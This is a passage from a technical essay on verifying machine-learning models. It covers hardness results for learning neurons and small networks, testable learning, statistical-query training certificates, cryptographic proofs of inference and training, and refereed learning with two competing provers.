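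*Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that no efficient algorithm, proper or improper, can guarantee a squared loss within a constant factor of the best neuron's, however large the constant. A neuron here is a function f(w·x), where f is a ReLU, a sigmoid or almost any other common activation function. The inputs may follow any distribution, and the labels may be arbitrary, as in agnostic learning.

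For statistical query algorithms, the result needs no unproven assumption. These algorithms request the average of some function over the task distribution and receive an answer within a set tolerance, without seeing individual examples. Many common learning methods work this way. Any statistical query algorithm would need either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than one over any polynomial.

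The result for all algorithms assumes that a problem about K-XOR formulas is hard. A K-XOR formula over n variables is a system of equations that each give the parity of K of the variables. If some assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination finds it, but this method fails once a small fraction of the equations may be wrong. The assumption is that there are constants b > 0 and η < 1/2 such that, for every large enough K, no polynomial-time algorithm given about n^(b·√K·log K) equations can distinguish a random formula from one in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − η of the equations. The best known efficient algorithm needs about n^(K/2) equations, which is far more for large K.

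The proof represents a parity with a single neuron. If bits take the values +1 and −1, the parity of K bits depends only on their sum, which is rarely far from zero when the bits are random. A polynomial of fairly low degree, followed by the activation function, can therefore reproduce the parity on almost all inputs. The polynomial is a weighted sum of products of bits, so a single neuron can compute it when given those products as inputs. Some neuron therefore has almost no loss when the labels follow a hidden parity, whereas every predictor has a loss above a fixed constant when the labels are coin flips. A learner that always came within a constant factor of the best neuron's loss could tell the two cases apart.

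So a single neuron has no doubly efficient distribution-free protocol with any constant slack α, at least for squared loss. The threshold functions from the blood-test example do have a protocol, with α = 2. They are also single neurons, but they have only one input and a step activation, and the problem becomes hard as the number of inputs grows.

### Gaussian inputs

No real dataset looks like a list of products of random bits. Much of the research on learning networks assumes better-behaved inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from the same bell curve.

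This makes a single neuron much easier. *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, gets within a constant factor of the best ReLU's loss. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the neuron's inputs. The method works because essentially all the points where it could stop are approximately optimal. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) also reaches a constant factor, under much milder assumptions about the inputs. For learners that can request labels, *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) extends efficient learning to ReLUs with any threshold, using close to the minimum number of labels.

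For the full guarantee, α = 1, the prover must get within ε of the best ReLU. As Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues summarize earlier work, this takes time n^F(1/ε) on Gaussian inputs, where F grows without limit as ε shrinks. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) derives this kind of hardness from the assumed hardness of lattice problems used in cryptography. So for one ReLU with Gaussian inputs, an efficient honest prover exists if the contract allows a constant slack, but not for the full guarantee.

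Adding a hidden layer makes the problem hard again. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) consider labels that equal the output of such a network plus a little Gaussian noise. Their theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow faster than √(d·log d), where d is the number of inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, √(d·log d) is about 157, so the network need not be enormous. The theorem also assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm can approximate, within a polynomial factor, the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If so, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than predicting the average label every time, even though a network with almost no loss exists.

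Learning networks with two hidden layers is hard even when the labels have no noise. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) start from functions on bits that are hard to learn, and use the signs of Gaussian numbers as the bits. A ReLU network is continuous and can't compute a sign exactly near zero, so they add a correction that suppresses the output for inputs where the sign is unreliable. A learner for these networks could then learn the original functions.

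The theorem rules out efficient statistical query algorithms unconditionally. For algorithms in general, it assumes that Learning with Rounding is hard. In this cryptographic problem, each label is the product of the input with a secret vector, taken modulo some number and then rounded. When the modulus is polynomial in size, a polynomial-time learner for two-hidden-layer networks would solve the problem in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. Both results apply to learning to a squared loss that shrinks polynomially with the number of inputs.

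In this case the verifier's job is easy because the best achievable loss is zero, so checking a network on fresh examples is enough to confirm that it is near-optimal. A seller who had planted the secret vector would know the right weights and could pass the check immediately, but a seller who has only examples can't find those weights in reasonable time. A better certificate would not help, because the difficulty lies in finding the network.

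Label queries, which let a learner request the label of any input, don't help a prover in general either. With them, an efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden layer from noise-free labels, but Chen and colleagues show that networks above some constant depth remain hard to learn. Their result assumes that either Learning with Errors, the noisy relative of Learning with Rounding, or a standard problem about discrete logarithms is hard.

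### What changed in 2026

Chen and colleagues listed a simpler case as open: networks with one hidden layer whose output weights are all positive. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) settled it in October in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm learns any positive combination of k ReLUs from Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in k, 1/ε and the number of inputs. It first finds rough candidates for the directions of the hidden weight vectors, then repeatedly refines them and discards bad ones, and finally fits the output weights by linear regression. The learner is only mildly improper, since its output is a linear function plus at most 2k ReLUs. The researchers came up with the ideas themselves but used OpenAI's GPT models to audit the proofs.

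Goel and colleagues had shown that fitting a sum of two ReLUs to an arbitrary training set is NP-hard, even when a perfect fit exists. The new result avoids this hardness because it assumes random inputs, whereas an arbitrary training set can contain adversarial ones. It is open whether the new result extends to networks with both positive and negative output weights, even without bias terms, and known lower bounds rule out a direct extension of the method.

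The algorithm also assumes that some network in the class generates the labels, apart from independent noise. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) drops this assumption for the same class, but its guarantee is loose. Apart from unavoidable noise, the learner's squared loss is at most about k³ times that of the best network, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, plus ε. With ten units, k³ is 1,000. If the best network misses the average label by a squared error of 0.001, the guarantee allows an error of about 1 before counting constants and logarithms, while always predicting zero gives an error of at most 0.55. The result is useful to a verifier only when the class fits the task almost perfectly.

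The assumptions behind the hardness results have also been challenged. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that Chen (a different researcher) announced an efficient quantum algorithm for Learning with Errors in April 2024, then withdrew the claim after two other researchers independently found a bug. In August 2026, Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for a related problem that would have broken lattice-based encryption, but the claim failed within days. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that an AI-generated attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, did hold up and ended the scheme's candidacy for a US standard.

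Learning with Errors itself remains unbroken, and researchers keep deriving new hardness results from it. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) does so for several classes of Boolean functions and reviews results on intersections of halfspaces, which are networks of threshold units that output 1 only if every hidden unit does. If a lattice assumption proved false, the statistical query bounds would still hold, but they cover only a restricted kind of algorithm.

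### Learners that can report a failed assumption

The positive results above depend on the inputs being Gaussian or similarly well behaved. A buyer can't confirm this directly from any finite sample.

Testable learning gets around this in the same way as testable verification. A testable learner, as Bun and colleagues define it, may reject only if the inputs depart from a reference distribution. Any model it outputs must have a loss within ε of the best in the class, whatever the input distribution. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

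Most testable learners check that simple statistics of the inputs, such as averages, variances and averages of higher products, match those of the reference distribution. They then fit a polynomial to the labels. Passing the check proves only that the inputs resemble Gaussian inputs closely enough for the polynomial to do well.

Agnostic learning of halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a plane it falls on, is intractable if the inputs can follow any distribution. With a Gaussian reference distribution, testable learning takes about n^(1/ε²) steps for n-dimensional inputs, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial for a fixed ε, but with 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1 it is 10^200 steps. These learners are also improper, meaning they may output a function that isn't a halfspace. Bun and colleagues obtain proper learners by letting the learner request labels or,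 with random examples only, by allowing a slack factor of 3.

A testable learner gives the buyer the same protection as a sound verifier and needs no prover. But it doesn't avoid the hardness results for hidden layers. It still has to succeed on Gaussian inputs, and Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues prove their theorems for those inputs. On photographs, a testable learner with a Gaussian reference could reject every time and still meet the definition.

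### Does success in practice answer the theorems?

Practitioners might object that these theorems concern strange task distributions, while gradient descent trains useful networks every day. They are right about the distributions. Hidden parities and planted cryptographic secrets look nothing like photographs, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show that any particular task is hard. Such a theorem also describes how the required resources grow with size, so it implies little about one network of a fixed size.

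But a network can be useful without being near-optimal. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, originally reached about 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark in which the classifier assigns each photograph one of 1,000 labels. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the same architecture with a better procedure and reached about 80 percent, without extra data. The benchmark has 50,000 validation images, so the sampling error in either figure is less than half a point.

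The newer weights show that the architecture's best achievable loss is at most about 20 percent. The original weights, with a loss of about 25 percent, were therefore not near-optimal for any margin below 5 points. Nobody could have known in 2015 how far they were from the best achievable loss, although anyone could measure their accuracy. An honest seller using the best methods available at the time would have failed a contract with a 3-point margin. The same uncertainty now applies to the 2021 weights, since their accuracy gives only another upper bound on the best achievable loss.

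The reply holds when training drives the loss almost to zero, because an accuracy check then shows that the network is near-optimal. For other tasks, it would need a theorem about real data, showing that a given training method reaches a near-optimal network whenever the task distribution has a specified property. The result on gradient descent for a single neuron has this form. Nobody has proved anything comparable for a large image network on photographs, and such a theorem could not cover the original ResNet-50 procedure on ImageNet with a margin below 5 points.

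The verifier would also need a way to test for the property on its own data, as testable learners do with their statistics. Otherwise the guarantee would depend on an assumption the buyer can't check. Without such a theorem, a protocol can still compare the delivered network with the result of a declared training algorithm, which an honest prover can produce.

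## Verifying a network against a declared training algorithm

Mutreja and Shafer propose a second definition of PAC verification, in which a named algorithm A takes the place of the hypothesis class. The verifier should accept a model h only if it does about as well as A would on the verifier's task distribution. Completeness and soundness keep their earlier form, but the condition on the accepted model becomes

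L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε,

where h_A is the model that A outputs, and E averages over A's random training examples and any other random choices it makes.

Their reason is that many popular algorithms work well in practice without proof that they produce a model close to the best in its class. A client willing to run such an algorithm only needs to know that the delivered model is no worse than the one the algorithm would have produced.

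A 2015 contract for ResNet-50 could have named the original training procedure, including the number of training images, with a margin of 3 points. An honest seller would pass, but the verifier could then accept losses of up to 28 percent, even though the architecture can reach 20 percent, because the guarantee is relative to the algorithm in the contract.

Mutreja and Shafer use the expected loss of the training algorithm A because its actual loss varies from run to run with the training examples. The verifier is supposed to need fewer examples than A, so it can't know the loss of any particular run.

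One of their examples shows that the new definition can require more than an algorithm's existing guarantee. The task is to choose a small set of junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction at one end. A greedy algorithm never picks more than twice the minimum number, and on some networks it picks exactly the minimum. Under the new definition, the prover must match the greedy algorithm's result on the actual network, up to the margin, rather than just stay within the factor of 2. If no junction has more than a fixed number of roads, a verifier needs on the order of √n random roads for a network with n junctions. Without a prover, finding even a set within the factor of 2 takes on the order of n random roads.

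The verifier still needs to know how well A would do on its distribution. Checking h's accuracy doesn't reveal that, and the verifier lacks the data to find out by running A. If A learns through statistical queries, the verifier can instead check a record of the prover's run of A.

### Gradient descent as a series of statistical queries

Gradient descent can learn from statistical queries, which return averages over the task distribution to within a tolerance τ. At each step it needs, for every weight, the average rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The loss must be smooth, like cross-entropy, because tiny changes to the weights usually don't change the number of wrong labels. Training a network with n weights takes n queries per step, and the answers determine the weights used in the next step's queries.

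Because of this dependence, the trainer needs many examples to answer accurately. If it computes every answer from one fixed sample, later queries can depend on accidents of that sample, and the answers drift from the true averages. Drawing a fresh sample for every query avoids the problem but multiplies the number of examples by the number of queries, k. More careful methods add noise to the answers or compute each one from a random part of the sample, which reduces the total to about √k/τ². In general, no method can avoid the factor √k.

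Checking the answers after the run takes far fewer examples. The list of queries is fixed by then, and a new sample can't have influenced it, so by Hoeffding's inequality a single sample of about log(k)/τ² examples gives accurate averages for all k queries. Mutreja and Shafer discovered this independently of Ngo and Kim.

Mutreja and Shafer's method can sometimes need even fewer examples. If the queries in each step divide the data into only s cells, and every query is constant on each cell, an identity test checks the answers with about √s/τ² examples, while running the algorithm can take s/τ². Network gradients don't have this structure because almost every image produces a different gradient.

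### Certificates that any user can check

Ngo and Kim turn this into a certificate of statistical validity that a trainer publishes once and anyone can verify. For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the certificate works as follows.

1. The trainer runs the algorithm, answering each query to within τ/3, and publishes the final model with the list of answers.
2. A user reruns the algorithm, feeding it the published answers instead of data, and confirms that it outputs the published model. The certificate need not contain the queries, because the rerun reproduces them.
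3. The user draws a sample of their own and estimates the average for every query to within τ/3.
4. The user rejects if any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3.

An honest trainer with the same task distribution as the user passes, because the two errors add up to at most 2τ/3. If the user accepts, every published answer is within τ of the true average on the user's distribution. The published model is therefore the result of a legitimate run of the algorithm on that distribution, even if the trainer's data came from elsewhere.

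For k queries, the trainer needs about √k/τ² examples and the user about log(k)/τ². The certificate takes about k·log(1/τ) bits.

These requirements are reasonable for a small model. Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression with 100 weights for 1,000 steps, which takes 100,000 queries, and a clinic in another town wants to use it. At τ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the hospital needs about 3.2 million patient records, the clinic needs about 115,000, and the certificate is about 83 kilobytes. The clinic rejects the certificate if its patients differ from the hospital's in a way that noticeably changes any of the averages. Gradient descent with accurate enough gradients provably approaches the lowest logistic loss, so in this case the certificate can support a claim that the model's logistic loss is near-optimal.

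The clinic can also protect its own patients' privacy while it checks. Ngo and Kim give a differentially private version, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published verdict. At a common privacy setting, this version needs only about 1,150 more records in this example, again ignoring constants.

### Ten million weights and 100,000 steps

A modest image network might have 10⁷ weights and train for 10⁵ steps, which makes k = 10¹² queries. At τ = 0.001, the user needs about log(k)/τ² examples, or roughly 30 million, up to a constant factor. If the tolerance is split in three and queries range from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 140 million examples for 95 percent confidence. The trainer needs about a trillion examples, while ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million images. Each answer takes about 10 bits, so the certificate is about 1.25 terabytes.

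The user also has to repeat the computation. Ngo and Kim say their verifier takes about as many steps as the original algorithm, but they count evaluating a query as one step. In practice, the user must compute the gradient for each of 30 million examples at each of 100,000 settings of the weights, or 3×10¹² gradients in all. Ordinary training with 256 examples per step computes about 26 million gradients, so the check takes about 100,000 times as much work.

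Even so, a tolerance τ of 0.001 may be too loose to catch a trainer who did no training. Suppose the gradient at the starting weights has length 1, with all 10 million entries of equal size. Each entry is then about 0.00032, just below τ/3. A dishonest trainer can publish zero as the answer to every query and pass the statistical check. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights if every gradient is zero, so the rerun outputs the untrained starting network, which matches what the trainer claimed.

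This doesn't contradict Ngo and Kim's theorem, which assumes that the algorithm reaches its goal whenever all the answers are within τ of the truth. Gradient descent on this network doesn't satisfy that assumption at τ = 0.001. A tolerance of 0.00001 would expose the trick, but it would also increase the number of examples the user needs from 30 million to 300 billion. Rescaling the queries helps only if no example has a gradient much larger than the average.

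### Where stochastic gradient descent departs from the model

Practitioners usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. With 256 examples, the estimate for each weight is typically off by a sixteenth of the standard deviation of that weight's gradient across examples. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the error is about 0.006, so an honest trainer who published these gradients would fail a check at τ = 0.001.

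Randomness also causes a problem for published certificates. Ngo and Kim divide a randomized algorithm into epochs, each of which starts with fresh random choices and then proceeds deterministically. (In machine learning, "epoch" usually means a pass through the training data.) An algorithm that randomizes only its starting weights has one epoch, while one that makes random choices at every step has as many epochs as steps.

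In an interactive protocol, the verifier can supply the random choices. A published certificate has to take them from a hash function, and a dishonest trainer can try many variations until the hash gives favorable values. If the trainer can evaluate the hash t times and the algorithm has ℓ epochs, the bound on the chance of successful cheating grows by a factor of (t+ℓ choose ℓ). For a billion evaluations, this factor is about a billion with one epoch and about 10⁴³ with five. Ngo and Kim therefore state their main result for a constant number of epochs, so it doesn't cover training with 100,000 random steps.

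Small batches can also let stochastic gradient descent learn things that statistical queries can't. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) considers batches of b examples with gradients rounded to multiples of ρ. If b is below 1/(8ρ), stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including those that learn parities from noise-free labels, which statistical queries can't do efficiently. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, stochastic gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries.

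With gradients rounded to multiples of 1/256, the first condition requires fewer than 32 examples per batch and the second requires well over 65,000. A batch of 256 meets neither condition, so neither result applies. With finer rounding, the same batch would meet the first condition. Abbe and colleagues designed their networks for the proof, and an ordinary image classifier probably doesn't learn the way theirs do. But given their result, one can't assume that every run of stochastic gradient descent has an equivalent in statistical queries.

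### Why more queries don't certify the whole class

Ngo and Kim show that proving a model near-optimal in its class by adding queries to the certificate takes an enormous number of queries. They first prove that a verifier that makes k statistical queries and reveals them to the prover can check all the answers at the end with about log(k)/τ² examples. But PAC verification of a class with VC dimension d takes at least about √d/ε² examples. If τ is close to ε, log(k) must therefore be at least proportional to √d, so k must be exponential in √d.

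The 10-million-weight architecture from the discussion of lower bounds has a VC dimension d of at least 368 million, so √d is above 19,000. If we ignore the constant in the exponent, the verifier would need more than 2^19,000 queries, while the training run above makes only about 2⁴⁰.

The result rules out an efficient protocol that certifies the best achievable loss of a large network class using only averages about as precise as the margin. It doesn't rule out a protocol with a much finer tolerance, because log(k)/τ² can then reach √d/ε² even for small k. It also doesn't cover verifiers that look at individual examples.

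### Proving the computation itself

According to Mutreja and Shafer, a verifier that has to rerun an algorithm can delegate most of the computation to the prover. For neural networks, cryptographers do this with a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights and data that the prover can't change afterwards. The prover writes every step of the computation as an equation between whole numbers modulo a prime and convinces the verifier that all the equations hold.

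Matrix multiplication suits this method well because each entry of the product is a sum of many terms. The sumcheck protocol checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, each of which halves the number of terms. The verifier checks other operations, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention layers, using tables of permitted input-output pairs. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing about the weights or data beyond the truth of the claim.

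Proving that a computation was done correctly usually takes at least 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They avoid most of this overhead by checking only a few random paths through the network, which takes milliseconds. Their method doesn't prove that every step was correct, and is designed mainly to detect a provider that runs a substantially different model.

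Full proofs of inference, the step where a trained model produces an output, have improved quickly. In 2024, zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them takes. A single processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds, but the proof doesn't hide the weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide them. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU.

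Training is harder to prove because each step adds a backward pass and a weight update, and a run has many steps. Kaizen, one of the earlier systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for a network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving the 100,000 steps in the example above one after another would take 2.8 years.

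Proofs for larger models cover only fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. In their own measurements, checking these proofs took 14 to 31 percent as long as producing them, and the longest 13-billion-parameter test needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

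*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take between two and four days to prove. A laptop can check the combined proof for a full run in 181 milliseconds. These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they give only a rough ranking. Liang and colleagues consider proving every backward pass in the training of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

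The proofs also apply to a rounded version of the computation. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems don't directly guarantee how close the result is to the exact real-valued answer. For example, the whole-number version of Solberg's 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the usual 16-bit version at only 86.3 percent of positions. A contract that relies on such a proof should therefore name the rounded algorithm as A and require testing of the rounded model.

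### Which part of the gap a proof closes

A proof of inference shows that an answer came from the weights the provider committed to. If a buyer has verified a model and then uses it over the internet, the proof prevents the provider from quietly substituting a cheaper one. The buyer learns nothing more from the proof about the model's loss or the best achievable loss.

A proof of training shows that running A on a committed dataset and random seed produces the delivered weights. To conclude that L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε, the verifier also needs to know that the dataset is a fair sample from its task distribution and that the run was typical.

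The seed is the easier problem. A trainer could run A with hundreds of seeds and deliver whichever result suits it, with a valid proof for that run. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the seed at random after the trainer has committed to the data. If runs of A usually differ by less than ε, one proven run is enough.

The training data is harder to verify than the computation. If the verifier supplies the data, it doesn't have to do the training computation, but it still needs all the examples. If the trainer collects the data, the verifier has to test it somehow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the value of any function of the committed data, such as the share of X-rays that come from one hospital, without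 seeing the data. But the data can still be skewed in ways that no auditor thinks to ask about.

Ngo and Kim's certificates don't have this weakness, because the user checks every average that influenced the training against their own sample. A proof of training could replace the rerun in step 2 of the protocol, but the user would still have to estimate a trillion averages, or pay the prover to compute them on the user's sample and prove the results.

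Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof. The trainer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that data without revealing the weights. The time this takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Adding up benchmarks of the main operations on 512 tokens, they estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. This gives L(h), the left side of the inequality, for a model the auditor can't inspect.

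The same method could measure the right side if the trainer also commits to a proven run of A. A seller with a secret training method could then show that its model does at least as well as the declared algorithm, without revealing the method. However, the seller has a reason to use poor data for the reference run, because a worse run makes its own model look better.

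## Choosing between two rival models with competing provers

If the reference model comes from a rival company that wants the contract, the buyer can expect the rival to have done its best, because it has no reason to make the seller's model look good. If a rival's model is from the same hypothesis class and its loss is lower by more than ε, the claim that the seller's model is near-optimal is false. The claim remains unproven even if many rivals' models do worse.

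ResNet-50 illustrates both cases. Wightman and colleagues ran one of their training procedures with 100 random seeds, and the accuracies clustered around 79.7 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. *Knowledge distillation* (2021) had already reached 82.31 percent by training a ResNet-50 to imitate a stronger network, so counting the 100 runs as failed challenges would wrongly suggest that the architecture can't go far beyond 80 percent. That one set of distilled weights also shows that even Wightman and colleagues' best network, at 80.4 percent, was not near-optimal for any margin below about 1.9 points.

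A seller could object that the rival is not in the class. For example, Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50 downsamples in a different layer of each block than the 2015 design does. A contract has to define the architecture precisely enough to prevent this dispute.

### Labelling only the disagreements

To refute a claim of near-optimality, the buyer has to show that one model has a lower loss than another. Inputs on which the two models give the same answer don't help, because both are right or both are wrong.

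Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models that answer yes or no to whether a scan shows a disease. The models disagree on 3 percent of scans, with model B right on 2 percent of all scans and model A right on 1 percent. B's loss is therefore 1 percentage point lower, however often both models are wrong on the other 97 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring both losses to within half a percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 88,000 labelled scans. Instead, the buyer can run both models on unlabelled scans and ask a doctor to label only those where they disagree. B is right on two thirds of these, so a majority vote over 54 of them picks B with at least 95 percent probability. The buyer would need about 1,800 unlabelled scans to find 54 disagreements.

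Even without labels, the disagreement rate limits how far apart two models' losses can be. If the models differ on 0.5 percent of inputs, their losses differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model against the old one, using the two accuracies and the share of predictions that changed. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one accuracy to within a percentage point at 99.99 percent reliability takes more than 46,000 labels. For common test conditions, the paper's methods need up to 100 times fewer.

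Comparing answers question by question also helps on small benchmarks such as HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the tester treats their scores as separate measurements. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

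The labelled disagreements must be a random sample of all disagreements. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, 2020, a different Wang) instead proposes a competition in which people label the images on which two classifiers disagree most strongly. This exposes weaknesses with few labels, but the model that wins on these extreme cases may not have the lower loss on the task distribution.

A buyer who invites many challengers also has to allow for luck. Suppose 20 rivals are only as good as the seller's model, and each takes an independent test with a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing it to be better. The chance that at least one appears better is 64 percent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the models'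 answers to each question.

### Two provers and one experiment

Even 54 labels may be too many if each one requires an experiment. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction often means synthesizing the proteins, purifying them, and imaging them with cryo-electron microscopy. In refereed learning, two competing provers help the verifier choose. At least one is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which.

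With 54 disagreements, the protocol could run as follows.

1. The verifier draws unlabelled inputs at random until it has 54 on which the models disagree, and sends these to both provers.
2. Each prover finds the true labels by experiment and reports them.
3. If the two lists match, the verifier uses them. They must be correct, because one prover is honest.
4. If the lists differ, the verifier runs one of the disputed experiments itself. The result exposes the liar, and the verifier uses the other prover's list.

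The verifier runs at most one experiment. With a single prover, it would need to know on the order of 1/η labels in advance to catch false ones, where η is the margin it allows on the loss. The provers still have to run all 54 experiments, so the method suits a market where the competitors have laboratories and the buyer does not.

It also assumes that repeating an experiment gives the same result. If results vary, two honest provers may report different labels, and the verifier could run the experiment itself and wrongly conclude that one of them lied.

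The general version of this protocol guarantees, with high probability, that the chosen model h satisfies

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε)·min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η,

where h₀ and h₁ are the two candidates. Here ε is a relative margin and η an absolute one. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, ignoring constants, the verifier draws about 100,000 unlabelled inputs and each prover labels about 100 of them. If the sample contains too few disagreements, the two losses are probably within η of each other, and the verifier can pick either model.

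The verifier only needs to run the models, so the protocol works for neural networks of any size, and the provers' work is modest. But the guarantee is the one PAC verification would give for a class with two members. If the candidates have losses of 40 and 45 percent, the verifier will pick the first, which may be far worse than the best network of the same architecture. The protocol can compare more candidates, and the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. However, someone has to run every candidate, so the protocol can't compare every network of one architecture.

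### Sampling disagreements that are too rare to find

An absolute margin is of little use when both models are very accurate. If one errs on one input in a million and the other on two in a million, a verifier with η = 0.001 may choose either, although the second makes twice as many mistakes. Canetti and colleagues' main result replaces η with a relative bound: the verifier picks a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, again with a single query to the ground truth. This holds for uniformly distributed inputs and, more generally, for any known distribution whose probabilities have a limited number of binary digits.

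The number of labels needed doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. If one model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the other's, the better model is wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of the inputs where the two disagree. For ε = 0.1 that is about 47.6 percent, and a majority vote over about 2,600 of these inputs, chosen at random, picks the better model with 95 percent probability. The provers can supply the labels as before.

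But if the models disagree on one input in a trillion, the verifier can't find 2,600 disagreements by drawing inputs at random. The provers may know where the models disagree, but a dishonest prover would offer only the disagreements that favour its own model. Canetti and colleagues solve this by checking sums over the whole input space.

Suppose inputs are strings of 100 bits, about 10³⁰ in all. Prover A states the total probability of disagreement, how much of it comes from inputs that start with 0, and how much from inputs that start with 1. The verifier checks that the two parts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one part is also false, and prover B points to a false part. A then splits that part by the second bit, and so on. After 100 rounds only one input is left, and the verifier can check A's claim about it directly. The provers then swap roles.

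To draw a random input on which the models disagree, the verifier treats all such inputs as segments laid end to end in a fixed order, each with a length equal to its probability. It picks a random point along this line and asks the provers which input's segment covers it. It then uses the same halving procedure to confirm the total length of the segments before that one. Only one input can pass this check, so a dishonest prover can't influence which input the verifier receives.

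For losses that measure how far a prediction is from the truth, the factor rises to 3 + ε. One large error can outweigh thousands of small ones, so the verifier samples inputs more often where the two predictions are further apart. On each sampled input, it computes each model's share of their combined error, and it chooses the model with the lower average share. Suppose the better model has an average error of 1 and the other has more than 3 + ε. Their predictions are then more than 2 + ε apart on average, so the better model's average share is below 1/(2 + ε), which is less than half. If the worse model's average error is only 2.5, the verifier may choose it. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, so the result doesn't cover squared loss, which is common in regression but violates that inequality.

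### What removing the absolute margin costs

To state the total probability of disagreements, an honest prover must know where the models disagree across the entire input space. If it can only run the models, this takes on the order of 2^d runs for inputs of d bits. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 24,576.

Access to the models' weights doesn't help in general. Canetti and colleagues show this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by some setting of its variables. They build two models from the formula. One outputs 1 when the formula is true and the first variable is 1, and the other when the formula is true and the first variable is 0. If no setting makes the formula true, both models always output 0, and a verifier can only guess which one matches the ground truth. Otherwise the models differ, and the protocol usually picks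 the right one. Measuring its success rate over repeated runs would therefore solve 3-SAT, for which all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. A small ReLU network can compute such a formula, so the same obstacle applies to networks.

The provers can be efficient if each model depends on only a few input bits. For two models that each use 10 known bits out of 1,000, a prover needs about a million evaluations instead of 2^1,000. Image classifiers depend on far too many pixels for this to help.

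The verifier must also be able to request any input's label and look up any input's probability. If it lacks either ability, it needs at least on the order of 1/η random samples, so η can't be zero. In Canetti and colleagues' proof for missing label requests, the two models differ on a single input of probability η, and the dishonest prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if the other model were correct. The verifier can't tell which prover is lying until that input appears in its sample.

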